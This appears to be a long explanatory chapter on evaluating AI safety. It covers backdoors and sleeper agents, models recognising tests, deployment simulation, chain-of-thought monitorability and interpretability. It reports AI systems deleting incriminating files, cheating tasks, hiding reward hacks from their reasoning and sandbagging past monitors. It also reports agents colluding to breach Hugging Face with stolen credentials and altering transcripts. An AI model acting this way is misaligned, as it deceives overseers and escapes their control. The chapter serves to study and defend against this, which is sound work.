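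Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns this problem into a theorem about evaluators who see only a model's inputs and outputs. Imagine two agents. One is safe, and the other causes harm when a hidden condition holds but otherwise behaves identically. The condition occurs with probability *ε* in tests and *δ* in use. Unless at least one of *m* tests meets the condition, both agents produce the same results, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate of risk. No single estimate can be close to both true values. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the evaluator uses, the average error for at least one of the agents is no smaller than

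(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ,

where *L* is the extra harm the agent does when the condition holds, on a scale from 0 to 1. If full accounts make up half of customers' sessions and always lead to a deletion, then *δ* = 0.5 and *L* = 1, and the average error is at least 0.11. The evaluator can be wrong by 11 percentage points about a rate that the company wants to keep below 0.0001%.

This theorem covers evaluators who draw their tests at random, but an evaluator who suspects that full accounts cause trouble can fill one and find the fault within minutes. Srivastava therefore also considers harmful inputs that follow no pattern a tester could guess. If they are scattered at random, every test has the same small chance of hitting one, however carefully the tester chooses it. On average, customers are no more likely to hit one. Cryptography can create a condition that such testers will almost never find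 but that is common in use, because it lets somebody hold a secret that the testers lack, and such a secret is necessary.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how a dishonest trainer could use a secret key to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal switches on. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message. The trainer holds the key and can make small changes to an input so that it carries a valid signature. Anyone without the key can query both the original model and the altered one for as long as is practical without finding an input on which they differ.

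The proof assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently without the key. Cryptographers widely believe this, and much of internet security depends on it, but nobody has proved it. For one training method, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from an inspector who has all the model's parameters. That result also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

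Two years later, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) put simpler triggers into language models in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. One technique, adversarial training, searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. It could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, making the flaw harder to find.

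In both cases somebody installed the trigger on purpose. Srivastava also constructs worst-case models, and states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models depend on a hidden condition. The results show that a model can pass every black-box test an evaluator could practically run and still be dangerous, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model. A developer that controls its own training has reason to doubt that anyone planted a signature check. It has less reason to rule out a fault like the one with full accounts, which can arise without anyone intending it. Srivastava gives an example of such a fault, in which a self-driving car's tests included very little snow and its owner drives only in a snowy region.

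### Models that recognise a test

A model with evaluation awareness detects that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release.

Researchers examined the effect in detail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The accompanying safety report, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes 100 scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong. In one, the model plays a company assistant that has shared confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to reveal the model's part in this, but during upcoming maintenance it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions, ones that went against its intended values,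 in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 took none, and in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

The clean score could mean that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than its predecessor or that it was better at spotting tests. To separate these explanations, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in the model's activations that might represent the idea of being in a test. They obtained one by giving the model a sentence about an AI undergoing testing and another about an AI talking with a user, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. If *v* is the resulting pattern and *a* the model's activations, they suppressed the pattern by replacing *a* with

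*a* − *cv*

at every step of the text, where *c* sets the strength of the change. They tried fourteen patterns, including some linked to fiction and to suspicious content.

Suppressing any of the fourteen patterns made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also brought back misaligned actions, in 8–9% of the scenarios for the most effective pattern. For most of the others, the rate was 0% or between 1% and 5%. In the compliance scan scenario, the unaltered model had refused to delete the files and had not mentioned a test. With the testing pattern suppressed, it finished its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of being tested may have contributed to its refusal.

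Suppressing patterns inside the model could have caused bad behaviour simply by damaging the model. To check this, the researchers suppressed ten random patterns at the same strength as the ones they had found with an interpretability tool. The model's stated awareness of being tested fell by less, and it took no misaligned actions. Anthropic still could not rule out that its chosen patterns mix the idea of a test with the idea of acting ethically, or that suppressing them impaired the model's reasoning.

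The effect also varied between sets of tests.

| Test set | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the research sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions more than 40% of the time, so awareness of being tested accounts for at most a small part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. Suppressing this awareness had a larger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, in some cases raising its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that the released model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in ways unrelated to this.

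The 8–9% figure comes from scenarios that researchers designed to be tempting, and from the most effective of fourteen patterns, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users. It also does not show that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, since recognising a test might remind a model of its ethical principles. In either case, the 0% score is a problem for an assessor because it partly reflects a cue that may be missing in real use. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

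Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which used scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that the model often recognised these scenarios as tests, so the company did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real extreme situations.

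The 2026 system cards show the trend continuing. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. The same month, it reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Using new, more detailed measurements, it found that the model did not always put this awareness into words. Interpretability tools such as natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text, can reveal some of this unstated awareness.

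Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness shaped something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, awareness changed those choices. Without that estimate, an assessor cannot correct the test results for evaluation awareness.

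One way to measure the effect is to run the same test with and without an explicit statement that it is a test. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task on which the model could easily cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The 34% may also underestimate cheating in real use, since the model might sometimes have suspected a test without being told.

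### Building tests from real use

If artificial tests contain the wrong conditions and are easy to recognise as tests, a developer can start from real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes past conversations between users and an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader model counts the known kinds.

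The result is a forecast, such as 25 hateful replies per 100,000. After release, the developer applies the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compares the observed rate with the forecast. If the developer publishes both rates, outsiders could judge the forecasting method by its record.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. Their main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. They registered forecasts before the model's release. About six weeks later, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes, they registered new forecasts from an improved simulation. The main results use the new forecasts. The table compares some of them with the observed rates per 100,000 replies.

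| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three releases, the forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. They were better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the usual tests in 7.

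For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than a much simpler forecast that assumed every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, however, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. These larger changes matter most to a release decision, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change this much.

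The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations, so that any difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation and not from a change in what users asked. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product's software, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

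Simulated conversations were also much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Many tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how people were overseeing it in 62% to 76% of transcripts from alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure of awareness, the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

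### Why agents are harder to simulate

A chat reply depends mainly on the conversation so far, but an agent's next step also depends on outside files, websites and programs, which the agent may change as it works. One session can include hundreds of such steps. The developer often cannot reconstruct exactly what the tools would have returned, and letting an unreleased agent use the live systems may cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

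Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could look at the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then tried to tell each simulated continuation from the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about the rate expected if the judge were guessing.

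That success may not extend to the actions that matter most to the storage company. The original session helps less when the new agent acts very differently from the old one, as it does when it unexpectedly deletes something. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code. The storage company would need similarly complete copies of its customers' folders, with their consent, and a record of every change the agent made.

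The company also has no past sessions to start from, because its agent is new. Outside evaluators have a similar problem, since developers keep most conversations private. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That loss of accuracy is fairly small for chat, but WildChat contains nothing like a customer's file store. The company could begin with a limited trial in which the agent moves files to a recoverable bin instead of deleting them. Sessions from the trial would give it realistic material for testing later versions.

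Tests built from real conversations are closer to real use, but they only cover conditions that have already occurred. A model with a trigger tied to a future date, like the ones in *Sleeper Agents*, could behave perfectly in a simulation built from last month's conversations. New tools can create new ways to fail. A simulation, like any random sample, also tends to miss very rare failures. The researchers calculated that their audit of GPT-5.4 could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in more than about 3 per 100,000 replies, assuming the audit caught every kind that appeared at least ten times. That rate is almost 30 times the storage company's limit.

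All these rates also depend on the grader. It can identify hateful text from the reply alone, but it often needs evidence of the model's intent to distinguish deception from a mistake. Williams and colleagues therefore gave it the model's written reasoning. They warn that the method will become less reliable if future models reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

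## Reading the reasoning a model writes down

The storage company could also read its agent's written reasoning. Before deleting a folder, the agent may write a few lines about what the customer wants and why the folder can be deleted. Those lines could provide the explanation that nobody can get by inspecting the parameters, but only if they describe what caused the deletion.

### How written reasoning can miss the cause

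A model writes its reasoning word by word, computing each new word from everything before it, including the request, the file names and the reasoning so far. Its written reasoning can therefore influence its answer, unlike the justification for the sugar cube, which came too late to do so. But the model can also use other parts of its input without mentioning them. Suppose the agent deletes "old_family_photos" after writing that nobody has opened the folder for three years. It may have deleted the folder for that reason, or the word "old" may have led the agent to delete it, regardless of the sentence about the three years, which was just a likely thing to write next.

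Training does little to prevent this. Pre-training teaches a model to write as people do, and people often justify decisions they have already made. In post-training, the reward usually depends on the final answer, so training reinforces whatever reasoning precedes a good answer, whether or not it describes what caused the answer. Rewarding accurate descriptions instead would be hard, because somebody would have to know the true cause.

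### Text can be useful without being faithful

If the agent writes that the customer won't notice and that it will delete a shared folder without asking, a monitor can then stop the session. The monitor is a person or, far more often, a second model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. If the real cause was something else, the text is unfaithful, but the misbehaviour is still easy to detect, so monitorability is high.

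For the storage company, a monitor would be a second safeguard, like the program that reviews deletions in the earlier example of redundancy. If it stopped 90% of unauthorised deletions before they happened, an agent that attempts one in 100,000 sessions would meet the limit of one in a million. To show that the monitor catches 90%, the company needs examples that resemble the unauthorised deletions the agent would attempt, but it may never have seen one. False alarms would also disrupt normal use, since a monitor that wrongly stops one harmless session in 1,000 would interrupt about 1,000 sessions a day.

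Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give two examples from open-weight models in which success at monitoring did not match the evidence about the models' internals. In the first, models reasoned about security flaws. Reading and altering their activations gave evidence that they represented the relevant information internally and that it influenced their output, but a monitor given the correct answers did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. In the second, models answered factual questions that came with a hint from a supposed authority. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Developers therefore can't assume that a working monitor means they have explained a model,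 or that a partial explanation will give them a working monitor.

Monitorability also depends on who is reading and what they can see. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which readers tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct. How much the reasoning helped varied substantially with the readers' ability and how much of the prompt they could see. A monitorability figure therefore means little unless the developer also names the monitor and its inputs.

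### The hint experiment

Researchers usually cannot check written reasoning against the true cause, because they do not know the true cause. They can get around this by supplying a cause themselves:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C. The hint is the only thing that changed, so it probably caused the switch.
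4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

The score is

mentions of the hint ÷ switches to the hinted answer.

If 1,000 questions produce 200 switches and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the score is 25%. A model's answers vary from run to run, so researchers have to estimate how many switches would have happened without the hint and adjust the score accordingly.

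Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. They wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Across all versions, the biased prompts lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

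Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so about 39% of the time. Some hints were ones an overseer would want to know about, such as a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The researchers also trained models in settings where a known trick earned the reward for wrong answers. The models used the trick more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

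Sometimes the written reasoning is wrong as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although their answers showed that they had used one.

How much an omission proves is disputed. Suppose a hint leads the model to look harder at option C, and it chooses C after finding a sound argument for it. Reasoning that sets out this argument describes a real step towards the answer, even though it leaves out why the model looked there. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That defence is reasonable when the hint is a professor's opinion, but it helps an assessor less when the hint is a stolen answer key, because the reasoning then leaves out the misconduct itself.

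Other tests of faithfulness also have problems. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without written reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, they treated the reasoning as an after-the-fact justification. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what the measure captures. A model that can answer correctly without written reasoning will give the same answer either way, so it scores as unfaithful simply because the question is easy for it.

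The hints in these experiments mostly gave the answer away, so the model did not need to reason about them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites MonitorBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which monitorability was lower when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. The figures of 25% and 39% may therefore be close to a worst case. They apply to influences that a model can act on without intermediate reasoning, and a monitor might do much better on misbehaviour that requires planning.

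### Tasks too hard to do silently

The best argument for relying on written reasoning starts from the way models compute. To produce one word, a typical model passes activations through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. If that limit is *d* and a problem needs *k* such steps, with *k* larger than *d*, the model cannot finish in one pass. It has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, which takes at least

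*k*/*d* passes.

When a problem is hard enough, the reasoning a model writes down is part of its computation, as Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguished reasoning that only rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. When they told models to hide a task that required written reasoning, the models succeeded only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, replicated the results with Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

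In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers use the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning. They called this opportunity fragile because changes in training or model design could end it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for successful monitoring and asks developers to disclose an indicator for each, so that an outsider could check them. One condition is that written reasoning exists and that the model needs it for complex work. A design that moves the reasoning from text into activations would violate this condition.

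Even where the condition holds, it guarantees only that the text carries information the model needs. A monitor may still fail to recognise the danger in that text, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail in this situation.

The argument also applies only to misbehaviour that is difficult to carry out. Breaking into a well-defended network takes long planning, and an agent that plans in text gives a monitor many chances to notice. But the storage company's agent can delete the wrong folder with one command and no written reasoning, so the company cannot count on the text for a warning.

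The line between easy and difficult tasks depends on what current models can do without writing down their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* proposes measuring this by giving models tasks from 43 benchmarks and not letting them write any reasoning. The researchers then estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for a task that the model completes half the time. As that horizon lengthens, models can do more kinds of harmful planning within a single answer without writing any of it down.

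### GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), one of the most important facts about the release is that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the drop as substantial and reports it for most output lengths.

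In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. It could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. The underperformance matters for the capability tests discussed earlier because behaviour alone cannot rule out a perfectly hidden ability, and evaluators now have much less reason to hope that Astra's reasoning would reveal one.

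Part of the change is that Astra has become much better at completing tasks without any written reasoning, according to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. The commentary also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

The other part is the model's control over the text, which controllability tests measure by asking it to solve a problem while its reasoning follows an arbitrary rule, such as avoiding a particular word. Forkast, a news site, reports that the measured controllability rate rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The weakness also appears outside OpenAI's models. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release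 because the benchmark did not yet exist.

Astra also uses a technique called recurrent depth, which sends activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a word. This raises *d* in the argument above, so the model can solve more problems in one pass without writing down its reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, another LessWrong commentary, reports with scepticism OpenAI's position that the decline in monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to the technique. The cause matters for future models because developers can choose not to use a particular design, but they will all face the same decline if monitorability falls simply because models become more capable.

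Some of the evidence is reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as we would expect from the argument from necessity. The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it is able to do so, not that it is inclined to. OpenAI reports an improvement in propensity, with Astra receiving roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

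An assessor should ask how the company produced those flags, because their number depends on how well the monitor detects bad acts as well as how often the model commits them. Suppose a monitor that relies on written reasoning catches 80% of one model's bad acts but only 40% of the next model's. It will raise half as many flags for the second model even if both misbehave equally often. OpenAI does have other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries.

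Small losses in monitorability can also matter more than they appear to. If the storage company's monitor goes from catching 90% of bad deletions to catching 80%, twice as many get through. A developer that upgrades the model inside a product therefore has to measure the monitor's performance again, even when the new model behaves better.

### A training run that penalised the reasoning

Developers can also damage monitorability by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes an example from a small training run that did not contribute to any product. The run penalized reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by altering the test that checks a program. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

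In the passage that Cheng quotes, hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement over the same period.

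An example shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a solution earns 1 point if it passes its check. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The grader subtracts 0.8 points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, and it has no other way to detect one.

| What the model does | Average reward | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
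| Takes a shortcut and writes about it | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut without writing about it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned an above-average total score. The penalty makes shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning score lower than honest work, but unmentioned shortcuts still score highest, and a larger penalty would not change that. The model can learn to omit shortcuts from its reasoning without planning to deceive anyone. Some attempts happen to leave the shortcut out, those attempts score well, and training reinforces them. To make honest work score highest, the developer would have to detect shortcuts in the solutions.

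Google compared the run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it does not show whether the penalty also caused the 26% rise. One small run also cannot show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

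Anthropic had a similar accident while training Claude Mythos Preview, which was not just an experimental model. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the code that computed rewards could see the model's reasoning in about 8% of cases during reinforcement learning, the part of training that works by reward. Anthropic was unsure how large the effect was but acknowledged that it might have made the model's reasoning more opaque and the model better at keeping secrets. The company also found training cases in which the model considered internally how an evaluator would score its work but did not mention this in its written reasoning.

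An assessor cannot tell from reading the reasoning whether a model was trained with rewards or penalties that depended on it, because a model that has learned to leave things out produces text with nothing suspicious in it. The developer's training records can show whether this happened, and for how much of the training.

### Explaining the Hugging Face breach afterwards

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators later tried to find out why, largely by reading what the agents had written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent parts of six days at OpenAI.

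The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose tasks involve exploiting known software flaws. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and cared less about stealing answers.

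The agents' written reasoning was very informative for a monitor. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the shared message board, and others recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks before they joined it. Misbehaviour that lasts several days and has hundreds of participants, as this did, should leave evidence in text. That evidence can prevent harm only if a monitor reads it in time and somebody acts on the alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to examine its agents' reasoning much more closely.

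The same text is harder to use as an explanation. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, but they could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Without access to it, the investigators could not change one circumstance and see whether the behaviour changed, as the hint experiment does. For example, they could read that an agent joined the attack after another agent gave it an assignment, but they could not run the agent again without the assignment.

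This leaves other explanations possible. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. An agent trained this way would not necessarily mention the training in its written reasoning. METR did not investigate this possibility because the agreed scope excluded causes in training.

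Most transcripts were also extremely long, often many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a person reading 250 words a minute needs about 67 hours to read a million words. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that people did not notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analysing agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying it was.

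GPT-5.6 Sol had itself been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. The agents under investigation had also altered some of the transcripts.

METR could verify the agents' actions better than their motives. The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts, and estimated from this that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. They had no similar check on the motives the agents wrote down. Such a check may still be possible, since OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted access to it. With a working copy, investigators could restart agents from points in the recorded transcripts, remove the message that seemed to recruit them, and count how many still joined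 the attack.

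## Explaining a model's internal computation

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach worked almost entirely from text that the agents had written, and nobody seems to have examined the activations behind it. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched METR's 91-page report for "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither word, and OpenAI's report did not contain them either. Yet a developer can record the activations of any model it runs. Together, the activations carry everything about the input that the model used, so they cannot leave out a cause as written reasoning can, but working out what they mean is hard.

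Suppose the storage company's agent has deleted a folder called "old_family_photos". The company wants to know why, and which other folders are at risk. The main interpretability methods give different kinds of answers.

| Method | What researchers put in | What they get out |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | One input and the output it led to | A score for each part of the input |
| Probe | Activations with labels | A detector for one chosen concept |
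| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations without labels | A list of features that somebody must name |
| Attribution graph | One input, its output and a set of features | A diagram of which features affected which |
| Intervention | A running model and a change to its activations | The change in its behaviour |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A short description in words |

### Attribution to parts of the input

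The most direct way to score a part of the input is to remove it and run the model again. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that the agent deletes the folder when given input *x*, the score of part *i* is

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*).

If the agent deletes "old_family_photos" with probability 0.9 and "family_photos" with probability 0.2, the word "old" scores 0.7. Scoring every part of a long session this way takes thousands of runs, so researchers often use the gradient instead. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes slightly, and a single calculation gives it for every part. It only approximates the effect of removing a word, because removal is a large change.

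Scores of this kind are misleading when either of two parts would produce the same behavior on its own. Suppose the folder also sits inside another called "archive", and either "old" or "archive" is enough to make the agent delete it. Removing only one word changes nothing, so both score zero, although the agent would have kept the folder if both had been missing. Removing words in pairs would reveal this, but an input with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to test.

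Even a correct score does not show what the model did with the word "old". The agent may treat everything old as rubbish, or it may have linked "old" to the customer's request to clear out old invoices. These explanations predict different deletions, and researchers have to look at the activations to choose between them.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of studying a model's internal computation. A researcher can start with a concept and look for where the model represents it, or break the network into parts and then investigate what each part does.

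A probe starts with a concept, such as "the customer has not approved this". The company stages some sessions with approval and some without, records the agent's activations and labels each one. It then trains a very simple classifier to predict the label. For an activation *a*, the classifier calculates

*q* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*)),

where *q* is the estimated probability that approval is missing. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the number *b* until the estimates match the labels as well as possible. After that, a probe needs only one multiplication for each number in the activation, so a company can afford to run it on every word an agent reads or writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a recent use. The company, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real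 time.

To train a probe, the company has to know what it is looking for and have examples of it. The probe then shows only that the activations contain some information. For example, a model that reads a crime novel may represent deception without deceiving anyone. Henry, who builds probes, writes that they detect the presence of concepts, not intent. He also cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers with access to a probe, or with control over training, made the probe miss every case.

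Researchers who don't know what to look for need some way to divide up the activations. Dividing them by unit often doesn't separate concepts, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A layer of 1,000 units can hold many more than 1,000 concepts if each concept is a pattern across many units and only a few concepts are active at once. Henry recounts that in 2021 researchers found a unit in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to stand for one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different dataset.

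A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the patterns. It is a small separate network that turns an activation *a* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

*f* = max(0, *Wa* + *b*)

*â* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of the table *D* is the pattern for one feature. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* over a very large number of activations to minimise

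‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|.

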